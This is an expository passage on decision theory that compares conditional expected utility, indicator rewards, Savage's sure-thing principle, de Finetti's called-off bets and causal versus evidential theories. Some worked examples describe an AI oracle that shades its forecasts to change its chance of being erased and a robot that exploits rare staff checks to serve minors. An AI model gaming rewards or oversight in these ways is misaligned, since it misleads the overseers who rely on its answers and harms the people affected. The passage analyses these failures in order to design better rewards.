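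Similarly, nobody could tell from these choices alone whether an agent disbelieved in Z or had nothing at stake if Z happened. In a paper in the journal *Risks*, the economist Drèze explains that probabilities and utility scales enter expected utility only as products, so choices reveal only the products. Drèze describes two ways to separate the factors. One is to observe how choices change when new information changes the probabilities, and the other is to observe actions that themselves change the probabilities. Drèze's example is a sailor who may face a storm and can take on extra crew to reduce the risk of losing the mast. What the sailor will give up for the crew reveals how much worse losing the mast is than a minor accident, which bets on the storm could not reveal.

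### The zero point

Actions that change the probability of E also make the indicator reward differ from conditional expected utility. Suppose act a gives E a probability of 0.1 and has a utility of 10 if E occurs, while act b gives E a probability of 0.5 and has a utility of 4 if E occurs.

| | Probability of E | Utility if E occurs | Expected indicator reward | Utility minus 10 | New expected indicator reward |
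|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Act b | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | −6 | −3 |

An agent that maximises conditional expected utility chooses a, because 10 is more than 4. An agent that maximises the indicator reward chooses b, because b makes the reward five times as likely. If we subtract 10 from every utility inside E, the first agent still chooses a, since 0 is more than −6, but the second agent switches from b to a.

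The subtraction changes the choice because the agent loses the constant only if E occurs. Subtracting k from the utilities inside E lowers each act's expected indicator reward by k times the probability of E under that act, which is 0.1k for act a and 0.5k for act b. The agent switches from b to a once k is greater than 2.5. Adding a very large constant would make the agent choose whichever act made E most likely, almost regardless of what happened in E, and subtracting one would make it choose the act that made E least likely.

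The constant c in Theorem 13 has the same effect, because

c I_Z + (1 − I_Z) R = c + (1 − I_Z)(R − c).

Paying the agent c when Z happens is equivalent to paying it c in every world and subtracting c from R in the worlds where Z doesn't happen. If Z is unriggable, any c works. Otherwise, c determines how much the agent wants Z to happen. *Utility vs Probability* likewise says that any zero point for the utility works until the agent can affect the event, after which the choice of zero is very important.

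The scoring rules −(F − o)² and 2oF − o² also have different zero points, which matters when an oracle's answer can affect whether that answer is erased. Suppose an oracle's true expectation for F, given erasure, is 6, and the variance of F is 4. An automatic filter withholds high forecasts more often than low ones, so the probability of erasure depends on the answer.

| Forecast | Probability of erasure | Expected −(F − o)² if erased | Indicator reward | Expected 2oF − o² if erased | Indicator reward |
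|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | −5 | −0.025 | 35 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 1% | −4 | −0.04 | 36 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 2% | −5 | −0.10 | 35 | 0.70 |

Given erasure, 6 is the best forecast under both rules. But with squared error, the oracle's expected reward from an erasure is negative, so of these three forecasts it chooses 5, the one least likely to be erased. With the other rule, an erasure is worth about 35 points, and it chooses 7. Each entry in the fifth column exceeds the matching entry in the third by 40, the expected value of F². A designer who tested the rules with a fixed probability of erasure would see no difference in the oracle's choice.

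Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar problem when the system can decide how long an episode lasts. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that subtracting a large enough constant from the reward at each step makes it best to end the episode as soon as possible. Adding a large enough constant makes it best to keep the episode going. The system receives the constant once per step, so the total it receives from the constant depends on the number of steps, just as the agent above receives the constant only when E occurs.

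The zero point also causes a problem in statistics, where dividing by the right quantity removes the problem. In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims estimate how well a new system would do from the records of an old one, such as a system that places advertisements. The standard method weights each recorded loss by the new system's probability of making the recorded choice divided by the old system's probability, then averages the weighted losses. For any given new system, the weights average 1 in the long run, but in a limited set of records their average can be much higher or lower.

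Suppose there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, and the old system picked outputs at random. The loss is −2 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one, so no system's true loss can be below −2. If no input appears twice in the records, a new system could repeat every recorded choice, right or wrong. Each record would then have a weight of 100, and the estimated loss would be −100 or lower. If we instead add 2 to every loss, correct outputs score 0 and wrong ones score 1. A system that avoids all the recorded choices then has a weight of zero on every record, so its estimated loss is zero, the same as a perfect system's.

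Swaminathan and Joachims divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights. Adding a constant to every loss then adds the same constant to every system's estimate, so the ranking stays the same. Dividing the expected indicator reward by P(E; a) works the same way and gives conditional expected utility.

### Very unlikely events

As with the oracle's erasures, a small P(E) doesn't by itself change the ranking of acts if E is unriggable, but it makes the argument more sensitive to errors in its premises. The ranking of two acts depends on the ratio of the probabilities they give to E, so a tiny absolute difference can change it. If E normally has a probability of one in a million, an act that adds another one in a million doubles the expected reward when the utility inside E stays the same. An agent would take such an act even if it reduced the utility inside E by almost half. A test that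 could detect only changes of at least a tenth of a percentage point in P(E) would miss this.

Any cost or reward that the designers forget to multiply by I_E also becomes more important. Let p be the probability of E and C(a) the part of the reward that the agent receives whether or not E occurs. The agent then maximises

p × E[U | E; a] + C(a).

Each unit of C counts as much as 1/p units of conditional expected utility. Suppose a more careful calculation would improve an oracle's expected score by 5 if its answer were erased, but the designers subtract 0.1 in every episode for the extra computing time. If 1% of answers are erased, the careful calculation adds only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 to the expected reward, which is less than the 0.1 subtracted, so the oracle does better by answering carelessly. If the designers subtracted the 0.1 only when an answer was erased, the careful calculation would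 raise the expected reward by 0.01 × (5 − 0.1) = 0.049, and the oracle would do it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke work through a case like this with a robot at a concert where only adults may drink. Half of the people arriving are adults, and the robot's impression of a person's age is right two times out of three. At the entrance the robot can give the person a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, in which case it loses 1. Staff then check 1% of people at random. If the robot has made a mistake, they correct it and fine the robot 1. Later the robot serves drinks at the bar, where it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

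The following table compares three policies for the entrance. In each case the robot later serves everyone who has a wristband and nobody else.

| Policy at the entrance | Expected reward | Expected reward if staff check the person |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone a wristband | 0.99 | 0 |
| Judge by appearance | 0.497 | 0.167 |
| Ask everyone for identification | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the ordinary reward, the robot gives everyone a wristband, including the teenagers. It is fined for only one person in 200 and earns money from the other 199 at the bar. The fine is meant to keep the robot honest, but it applies only when staff check, while the robot is rewarded for selling drinks whether they check or not.

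Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by multiplying the whole reward, including the income from drinks, by the indicator of a staff check. Each policy's expected reward is then one hundredth of the figure in the last column, and the policy of judging by appearance has the highest. The robot acts as if staff checked everyone, although it knows they check one person in 100.

This also affects how the robot behaves at the bar. Suppose a person looks like an adult and is still wearing the wristband the robot gave them. In the worlds that count toward the robot's reward, this person must be an adult, because the staff would have removed a teenager's wristband. The robot therefore serves the drink, even though it estimates the probability that the person is an adult at 200/299, or about 67%. About a third of the people it serves in this situation are teenagers.

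## Conditional preference and called-off bets

The derivations so far show what an agent would choose, given probabilities and a reward. In the mid-twentieth century, decision theorists worked in the other direction, starting with a person's choices and trying to recover the person's beliefs. Because they had not yet derived any probabilities, they couldn't define a preference given an event by comparing conditional averages. They needed a definition based on choices that somebody could actually face.

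### Making two acts agree outside the event

*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a property. Its value to him depends partly on the next presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. He therefore buys without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and thought that hardly any other decision principle was so readily accepted.

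The principle couldn't serve as an axiom in this form, because it refers to what the businessman would do if he knew something, and Savage's theory has no concept of knowledge, only states, consequences and acts. A state settles everything the agent is uncertain about, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The agent ranks the acts, and everything else, including probability, has to be derived from that ranking.

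Savage solved this by noticing that a preference given E shouldn't depend on what the acts lead to when E fails. We can therefore change those outcomes, as long as we change them in the same way for both acts. For example, an investor might be choosing between two plots of land, where E is the event that a railway station opens nearby.

| | Station opens | No station |
|---|---|---|
| Plot A | 9 | 1 |
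| Plot B | 6 | 7 |
| Plot A with a guarantee | 9 | 4 |
| Plot B with a guarantee | 6 | 4 |

We can find out which plot the investor prefers given E by guaranteeing that, if no station opens, we will take back whichever plot they bought and give them something worth 4. An investor who would buy plot A with this guarantee prefers A to B given E, even if they would buy B without it.

This works only if the guarantee's value of 4 doesn't matter, which Savage's axiom P2 ensures. Suppose that f and g have the same consequences as each other outside E, and so do f′ and g′. Inside E, f′ matches f and g′ matches g. The axiom requires that if the agent doesn't prefer f to g, it doesn't prefer f′ to g′ either. The ranking of the two plots would therefore have to stay the same if the guarantee were worth 0 or 1,000, or 2 in some states and 50 in others. Many writers now use the name "sure-thing principle"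 for P2 itself.

An agent that maximises expected utility always satisfies P2. If the common part has an average utility of k when E fails, the expected utility of f is

P(E) × E[U | E; f] + P(not E) × k,

and the formula for g has the same second term. Subtracting one from the other removes k and leaves P(E) times the difference in conditional expected utility. So if P(E) is positive, the preference given E ranks acts by their conditional expected utility.

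The indicator reward is the case in which the common part is worth zero, and the constant c in Theorem 13 is another choice of common part. Savage changes the acts so that they lead to the same consequences outside E. The designers of an oracle can't do that, since one published forecast may start a bank run and another may not. Instead, they give the oracle the same reward for all consequences outside E.

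Savage also related the definition to what an agent would plan to do after learning whether E occurs. If the investor can wait for the railway company to announce its decision, the investor has four possible plans.

| Plan | Station opens | No station |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A in either case | 9 | 1 |
| Buy A if the station opens, otherwise B | 9 | 7 |
| Buy B if the station opens, otherwise A | 6 | 1 |
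| Buy B in either case | 6 | 7 |

The second plan is best, whatever the probability that a station opens. In general, if two plans differ only in what the agent does if E occurs, the agent's preference given E determines which plan it prefers. Any plan to buy B if the station opens could therefore be improved by switching to A in that case, whatever the agent plans to do in the other case. An agent can work out its preference given E in advance by checking what it would do under the best plan if E occurred.

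### Consequences and influence

Learning that an event has occurred sometimes seems to reverse a preference between two things. In one of Savage's examples, a person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic wouldn't be near water. Savage replied that the consequences the theory needs are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and that owning a racket is not one of them. With descriptions this full, learning where the picnic is can't change which experience is better. Savage made this another axiom, P3.

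One drawback of the axioms is that they also apply to acts that lead to the same consequence in every state. In *Subjective Expected Utility*, a 1981 review of theories of this kind, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn points out that such acts are often impossible. For example, no act can lead to carrying an umbrella on a bright, sunny day in a state where it rains. Savage thought people could still say how they would rank such acts, but Fishburn reports that some theorists find the use of these acts the most objectionable part of the theory.

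The theory also assumes that acts have no influence on which state is true. *Reconciling Savage's and Luce's modeling of uncertainty* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2016) shows why this matters with the example of a person who enjoys smoking. Whether or not this person develops lung cancer, life is more pleasant with cigarettes, so the businessman's reasoning recommends smoking even though smoking makes cancer more likely.

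| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Probability of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | 10 | 20% | 8.2 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | 9 | 2% | 8.82 |

Smoking is better by 1 in both columns but worse overall, because it makes the bad column more likely. Savage's theory excludes the example by requiring states that the agent can't influence. Chai and colleagues note that such states can be hard to find in ordinary decisions. Whether a student passes an exam, or a new company survives its first year, depends partly on what the student or founder does.

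### Null events

Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, so what an act leads to in a null event doesn't affect any decision. If the agent maximises expected utility, the null events are the ones it gives a probability of zero. Any event contained in a null event is null, and so is the union of finitely many null events. If every event is null, the agent doesn't care what happens to it, whatever it thinks is likely. Savage excluded this case with a further axiom.

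If "not E" is null, the agent's preference given E is the same as its ordinary preference. An agent with an indicator reward treats "not E" as null, however probable it thinks "not E" is.

If E itself is null, the agent is indifferent between all acts given E, so the definition doesn't determine what the agent would want if E occurred. This is awkward because people can have clear preferences about events they have ruled out. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* gives the example of a firm that won't invest in certain technologies for electric vehicles, however profitable they would be if viable. If the firm maximises expected utility, its refusal means that it gives their viability a probability of zero, so it is indifferent between all bets on which of them is viable. The paper proposes a different theory, in which the firm can still prefer a bet on two technologies to a bet on battery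 vehicles alone.

### When the common part matters

In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices in which many people violate P2. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble B | 0 | $5 million | $1 million |
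| Gamble C | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
| Gamble D | 0 | $5 million | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. Many of them also choose D over C because both gambles will probably pay nothing and D has a much larger prize. Let E be the event that the ticket is one of the first 11. Outside E, A and B have the same prize, and so do C and D. Inside E, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to also prefer C to D.

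No utility function can explain the usual pattern either. A has a higher expected utility than B exactly when 0.11 u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u(0), and C has a higher expected utility than D under the same condition.

A person with this pattern has no well-defined preference given E in Savage's sense, because their preference depends on the constant payoff outside E, which made no difference in Theorem 13. They prefer the safe option if that payoff is a million dollars and the risky one if it is zero.

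The pattern can also cost them money. Suppose they own gamble C and pay $1 to exchange it for D. An official then announces whether the ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, D pays nothing, as C would have done, and they have lost $1. If it is, C pays $1 million for certain and D gives a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If they now prefer the certain million, they will pay another $1 to change back to C. Whatever the announcement, they end up at least $1 worse off than if they had kept C. If they would instead prefer the risky option after the announcement, they lose money in the same way when they start with B and pay to exchange it for A.

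This argument works only if the person doesn't look ahead. Someone who expected to change back could refuse the first exchange, and someone with enough resolve could make the exchange and then keep D. Others defend the pattern by describing the prizes more fully. Winning nothing with B means having given up a certain million, which may be worse than winning nothing with D. B and D then no longer match inside E, so P2 doesn't apply. Savage redescribed the picnic in a similar way, but if we allow such redescription without limit, we can use it to excuse any violation of P2. Fishburn writes that people often violate the assumptions of expected utility theory, even after careful thought, but that many theorists still think it is the best account of how people ought to choose.

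Cautious decision rules can violate P2 more severely. Suppose an agent ranks acts by their worst possible result and compares two acts that yield 3 and 5 if E occurs. The agent prefers the second act if both yield 100 when E fails, but is indifferent if both yield 0, because their worst results are then equal. An indicator reward would give such an agent no reason to choose the better act.

### Called-off bets

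Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) treated a person's probability for an event as a betting price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the standard form of these bets. A bet on H with stake S costs qS and pays S if H is true, so the buyer gains S − qS if H is true and loses qS if it is false. A person's probability for H is the value of q at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet.

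A conditional bet on A given E has three possible results. Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that the buyer wins if both events occur and loses if E occurs without A, and that the bet is called off if E doesn't occur. De Finetti developed a three-valued logic from this idea, in which a statement such as "if E, then A" can be true, false or void.

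The same idea works for any uncertain quantity X. The buyer agrees to pay x and receive X, but the two sides cancel the deal if E fails. The buyer's net gain is therefore

I_E (X − x).

The value of X given E is the x that makes this bet fair, so that its expected value is zero. Since x is a fixed number, the expected value is E[I_E X] − x P(E). Setting this to zero gives

x = E[I_E X] / P(E).

By the product identity, this is the conditional expectation E[X | E].

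For example, let X be the number of goals in tomorrow's football match and E the event that the match goes ahead. The table gives the payments in pounds for three deals that each pay £1 per goal.

| | No match | 1 goal | 3 goals | 5 goals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Plain ticket, I_E X | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Called-off bet at x = 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
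| Ticket with a refund of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The plain ticket pays nothing if there is no match, so it has the form of an indicator reward. It is worth £2.40. Dividing that by 0.8, the probability of a match, gives £3, the fair price for the called-off bet. This corresponds to an average of three goals if the match goes ahead.

The last row is a ticket that pays X if E occurs and refunds its own price otherwise. If the price is x, the ticket is worth

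E[I_E X] + x P(not E).

The fair price x for the called-off bet satisfies E[I_E X] = x P(E), so the ticket's expected value is x P(E) + x P(not E) = x. When P(E) is positive, no other price equals the ticket's expected value. If the ticket cost £2 and refunded £2, it would be worth 2.4 + 0.2 × 2 = £2.80, and buyers would expect to make a profit. If it cost and refunded £4, it would be worth only £3.20.

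The refund also changes what the owner wants to happen. Someone with a plain ticket hopes the match goes ahead, because the ticket is then worth £3 on average instead of nothing. Someone with the refund ticket gets £3 back if there is no match and expects £3 if there is one, so they would gain nothing on average by making the match more or less likely, unless they knew something about how many goals there would be.

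### The sure-loss argument

In de Finetti's approach, a person could state three prices separately: p for a bet on E, q for a bet on A and E together, and r for a called-off bet on A given E. The usual rule for conditional probability requires q = rp. If the person's prices break this rule, someone else can combine the bets into a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the person loses money whatever happens.

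Suppose a fan thinks a match will go ahead with probability p = 0.8, and that the home team will win with probability r = 0.5 if it does. The fan should quote 0.4 for the match going ahead and the home team winning, but quotes q = 0.3. A bookmaker then offers three bets at the fan's own prices.

| The fan's gain or loss in pounds | Home win | Match without a home win | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
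| Buys a called-off bet on a home win, stake 100, price 50 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Sells a bet on a match and a home win, stake 100, price 30 | −70 | 30 | 30 |
| Buys a bet on the match going ahead, stake 50, price 40 | 10 | 10 | −40 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The third bet has a stake of r × 100 so that it exactly cancels the differences between the columns. With a stake of 1 on the first two bets and r on the third, the fan's total is

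q − rp

in every column. If q is too low, the fan loses. If q is too high, the bookmaker takes the other side of all three bets and the fan loses again. If q = rp, the total is zero and this combination can't hurt the fan.

The argument assumes that the fan will take either side of each bet at the stated price, and that accepting one bet doesn't change what the others are worth. This is reasonable when the stakes are small compared with the fan's wealth. The argument also assumes that the fan can't affect the match. A groundskeeper who could flood the pitch might accept bets at prices that had little to do with the weather.

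All three prices are set at the same time, before anyone knows whether E will occur. In *Conditional Prevision and Probability*, a chapter of a later textbook, de Finetti stresses that every probability is already conditional on what the person knows at the time. The fan's 0.5 therefore depends on both today's team news and the assumption that there will be a match.

If P(E) = 0, the formula for x divides by zero. Every called-off bet then has an expected value of zero at any price, and the sure-loss argument requires q to be zero but does not determine r. People may still think that one price is right. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that it lands on either of two particular points is zero, but even odds seem natural given that it lands on one of them. That price has to come from some further principle.

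In Savage's scheme, two bets that are both called off when E fails are acts that agree outside E, since they leave the bettor with the same money there. The preference given E therefore decides between them. De Finetti's method yields a number as well as a ranking because it treats the value of money as proportional to the amount.

### Acts that cover only one event

Both methods compare options given the same event. They can determine whether an investor prefers plot A to plot B given a station, but they don't directly compare plot A given a station with plot B given no station. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* objects that Savage's theory eliminates the event on which the agent conditions. It departs slightly from Savage by giving the agent a separate ranking for each event. Luce and Krantz (1971), in *Conditional expected utility*, went further by putting acts conditional on different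 events into a single ranking.

Luce's favourite example, as Chai and colleagues recount it, was a trip from New York to Boston by airplane, bus, car or train. Suppose each has ten possible outcomes. A state in Savage's theory specifies an outcome for all four, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 states, and the traveller needs 9,999 probabilities. These include the probability that both the flight and the drive would be late, although the traveller will take only one of them and may never learn how the other would have gone. Considering each option separately requires only 9 probabilities per option, or 36 in total.

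Luce and Krantz therefore let an act be a function on part of the set of states. The act f_A assigns a consequence to each state in the event A and says nothing about the rest. The agent can compare f_A with g_B even if A and B have no states in common, provided that neither event is null. Fishburn gives their main result. If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are probabilities and utilities such that the agent prefers f_A to g_B exactly when

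E[U(f) | A] > E[U(g) | B].

Here is a small example with two ways to travel.

| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Flight on time | 0.3 | 10 |
| Flight late | 0.1 | 2 |
| Bus on time | 0.5 | 7 |
| Bus late | 0.1 | 1 |

The flight has a conditional expected utility of (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2)/0.4 = 8, and the bus has (0.5 × 7 + 0.1 × 1)/0.6 = 6, so the traveller flies. Without the division by each event's probability, the flight would score 3.2 and the bus 3.6, and the bus would score higher only because its event is more probable.

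If A and B have no states in common, the axioms let us combine f_A and g_B into an act that follows f in A and g in B. Its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by the relative probabilities of A and B, which is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8 in the example. If f_A and g_B are equally good, their combination must be just as good. If the agent prefers one act on A to another, it must keep that preference when we combine each with the same act on B, which is a version of the sure-thing principle. The theory also requires that, for every act and every non-null event, there is an equally good act on that event. To give each consequence a utility of its own, the theory assumes that receiving a consequence throughout A is as good as receiving it throughout B.

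Luce and Krantz describe these conditions as less demanding than Savage's, but in *Conditional expected, extensive utility* (1972), Luce concedes that several of the axioms are complex and "seem a bit artificial", and offers an easier set. The easier theory requires the utility of receiving two things together to equal the sum of their separate utilities. This conflicts with the evidence, as Luce acknowledges, because people usually value a second helping of something less than the first.

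Fishburn published his own theory in 1973 in *A Mixture-Set Axiomatization of Conditional Subjective Expected Utility*. It ranks pairs of an act and an event, where the acts may be lotteries over simpler acts. An agent prefers the pair (x, A) to the pair (y, B) if it would rather do x, assured that A holds, than do y, assured that B holds. The theory does not require acts that have the same consequence in every state, and it allows an act's value to depend on the state as well as on what the act produces.

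Fishburn's axioms constrain how preferences respond to lotteries and to combinations of events. If A and B don't overlap, and doing x is at least as good given A as given B, then doing x given "A or B" must rank between the two. Its utility is a weighted average of the utilities of x given A and x given B. Another axiom requires that, for any two events that don't overlap, some act is better given the first and some act is better given the second. Fishburn admits that this will sometimes fail in realistic situations. A further axiom makes the weights behave like ordinary probabilities. Without it, they need not add up correctly.

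In this theory, the agent has conditional preferences for every event that contains at least one state, even if the event has probability zero. This is possible because the agent compares acts on the assumption that the event holds, and the theory never has to divide by the event's probability.

### What a comparison across events could mean

An experimenter can test a preference given E by offering two acts with the same result outside E. Testing whether someone prefers f given A to g given B is harder, because the experimenter would have to offer a choice that makes A true if the person picks f and B true if the person picks g. This is possible with flights and buses, but not with sunshine and rain. Fishburn acknowledged in 1974 that comparing pairs with different events might raise conceptual difficulties.

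The combined acts make the problem worse. When the traveller chooses between f_A and g_B, the traveller decides which event occurs, but when the two acts are combined, the theory weights them by probabilities, as if chance decided. It is then unclear what the flight's probability of 0.4 means. As Fishburn points out, it can't be the probability that the traveller will choose to fly, because a traveller who prefers flying will fly with probability 1. It also can't be the probability that the flight will be either on time or late, because that is 1 whatever the traveller does.

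Luce and Krantz preferred to bring in an outside event, such as the toss of a biased coin. The combination then means "fly if the coin lands heads and take the bus if it lands tails", and 0.4 is the probability of heads. This makes sense for simple combinations, but the theory also contains stranger ones. One of Fishburn's examples combines flying in foul weather with taking the bus in fair weather. If the probability of foul weather is 0.25 and doesn't depend on the coin, the weight on flying is

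(0.4 × 0.25) / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75) = 0.1/0.55,

or about 0.18. This number has no obvious role in planning a trip. Fishburn concluded that the theory has serious problems of interpretation and continued to rate Savage's as one of the best available.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a theory of decision shouldn't contain probabilities for the agent's own acts. An agent chooses the act it likes best, and the act's probability doesn't affect the choice. Bets can't reveal such a probability either. If someone offers me a bet that I will wear shorts outdoors today, I only need to decide whether the winnings are worth being cold, not estimate how likely I am to wear them. When people say they are unlikely to wear shorts next winter, Spohn thinks they mean that they are unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would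 be the best choice.

The theory therefore also can't contain an unconditional probability for an event that depends on the act. Suppose the chance of arriving late is 0.3 by air and 0.1 by bus, and a model gives lateness an overall probability of 0.15. The model then implies that the traveller will fly with probability (0.15 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.25, which is a probability for an act. Spohn finds the same flaw in Luce and Krantz. If f_A represents flying, then A consists of the states in which the traveller flies, so P(A) is in effect the probability of flying.

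Spohn's remedy is to read f_A as the ordinary act f, on the hypothesis that the agent has learned that A holds. The agent's acts then have no influence on A, and any act really available to the agent must be defined for every state. On this reading, conditional acts add nothing to Savage's treatment of belief, but Spohn sees a real advance in the treatment of utility. Without the axiom that a consequence is equally good in every event, Luce and Krantz's theory allows a consequence's value to depend on the state in which the agent receives it. A tennis racket can be worth more inland than at the beach without being redescribed as an experience.

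Chai and colleagues agree with Spohn that it is hard to see how the same event could be up to both the agent and chance. They also show how to recover comparisons across events from choices that Savage's theory allows. Take an ordinary act G and an event A, and replace everything that G yields inside A with a single consequence c. Leave G alone outside A, and adjust c until the agent is indifferent between the old act and the new one. The parts outside A cancel, which leaves

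P(A) × U(c) = E[I_A U(G)],

so U(c) is the conditional expected utility of G given A. This c plays the same role as the fair price x of a called-off bet, but it can be any kind of consequence and needn't be money.

In the trip example, let G yield the flight's utilities in A and the bus's in B, so that its expected utility is 6.8. Replacing the flight's results with a constant 8, or the bus's with a constant 6, leaves this total unchanged. The comparison between the flight given A and the bus given B then becomes a choice between a sure 8 and a sure 6, which an experimenter could observe without giving anyone control over A or B. But the method relies on consequences that the agent could receive in any state, a feature of Savage's theory that Luce and Krantz wanted to avoid.

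Luce later gave up the combined acts. In a book published in 2000, which Chai and colleagues quote, he wrote that the choice of how to travel "differs deeply from the statistical risks entailed by that choice". In this version, the traveller first chooses a way to travel and then faces only the uncertainties that belong to it. Chai and colleagues translate it into Savage's terms by keeping all 10,000 states but not requiring every set of states to count as an event. "The flight is late" and "the drive is slow" are events, but their conjunction is not, so the traveller never has to give it a probability. The number of probabilities falls to 36, as Luce wanted. Choosing to fly no longer makes an event true, but only determines which events matter to the traveller.

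Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, treats "h if E" as a prospect that can be desirable in itself. Its desirability is P(E) times how much more desirable E would be with h than it is on average. If E has a probability of 0.4 and an average desirability of 6, and h would raise this to 8, then "h if E" has a desirability of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Halving the probability of E would halve this value, whereas Luce and Krantz's measure would stay at 8. Bradley's measure has the form of an indicator reward whose zero point is the average desirability of E, so an unlikely event can't contribute much however good h would be in it.

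The following table compares the four main theories.

| | What happens outside E | Can E depend on the act? | If P(E) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | Both acts have the same consequences, whatever these are | No | E is null, and the agent is indifferent between all acts given E |
| de Finetti | The bet is off and the buyer gets the stake back | No, because the argument uses a single price for E | Every price is fair, so the bet doesn't determine a conditional value |
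| Luce and Krantz | The act has no consequences there | Yes in the original theory, but not on Spohn's reading | There are no acts conditional on E |
| Fishburn (1973 theory) | The agent ignores it, having an assurance that E holds | No, because the probabilities are the same for every act | The agent still has preferences given E, unless E is empty |

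## Learning that an event occurred and supposing that it did

Fishburn's 1973 theory concerns what an agent would choose if it were assured that an event holds. We can understand this assurance in more than one way. *Subjunctive conditional probability* (Schwarz 2018) gives the example of who wrote *Hamlet*. If we learn that Shakespeare didn't write it, we should conclude that somebody else did, because the play exists. But if we imagine that Shakespeare hadn't written it, probably nobody would have. In the first case we treat the supposition as evidence about the actual world, and in the second we ask what would follow from changing that world.

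"Given that the answer is erased" has three readings. We may have learned that an erasure occurred. We may suppose that somebody brings one about. Or we may take a week in which people read the answer and imagine that they didn't, with everything else unchanged. The conditional averages in the earlier derivations all treat the event E as evidence. They leave open how to treat the act, because "the probability of E if the agent takes act a" also has more than one reading.

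### The value of news

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in 1965 that treats everything as evidence, including the agent's own acts. "I do a" is a proposition like any other, and the agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, gives the formula as

V(A) = Σ P(C | A) × V(A and C),

where Σ means that we add up the terms for all the possible consequences C, exactly one of which will occur. Jeffrey called V(A) the desirability of A. The formula holds for any proposition with a positive probability, so we can also apply it to the combined news "E occurs, and I do a":

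V(E and a) = Σ P(C | E, a) × V(E and a and C).

This is the conditional expected utility E[U | E; a], with both the event and the act treated as evidence.

An act is usually good news because it has good effects, but it can also be good or bad news about things it does not cause. Armendt uses an example from the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. A person values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 and cancer at −1,000. The table gives the probability of each result conditional on smoking and on refraining.

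| | Pleasure and cancer | Pleasure only | Cancer only | Neither | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −998 | 2 | −1,000 | 0 | |
| Smoke | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −738 |
| Refrain | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −260 |

Refraining is much better news than smoking, because people who refrain probably lack the gene. But refraining doesn't remove the gene from anyone who has it. A person who refrains for this reason gives up the cigarette and gets only a good sign in return. Critics call this "managing the news".

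### What an act would bring about

Causal decision theory asks what an act would bring about. In the version by Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a person weighing a decision considers, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. The formula is

U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, O would happen) × V(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that Gibbard and Harper used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in attaining goals.

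This formula needs a fact about which outcome each act would have, and sometimes there may be none. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines being offered a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays $1 if won. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true of taking the bet. Both get a probability of zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero and permits buying it, even though the buyer is certain to lose at least $99.

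David Lewis avoided the problem by averaging over dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account, K, of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does, and K can specify chances instead of definite outcomes. Lewis's formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K).

Jeffrey's formula, applied to the same hypotheses, is

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A and K).

The only difference is in the weights. Jeffrey's agent treats its own act as evidence about which K is true, while Lewis's agent doesn't, because nothing it does can change K.

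In the smoking example, we can let K specify whether the person will get cancer, since smoking doesn't affect that. From the figures in the table, smoking is better than refraining by about 1.8 whether or not the person will get cancer. Smoking therefore has the higher U whatever the probability of cancer. In the earlier smoking example, where cigarettes did cause cancer, both theories would recommend refraining.

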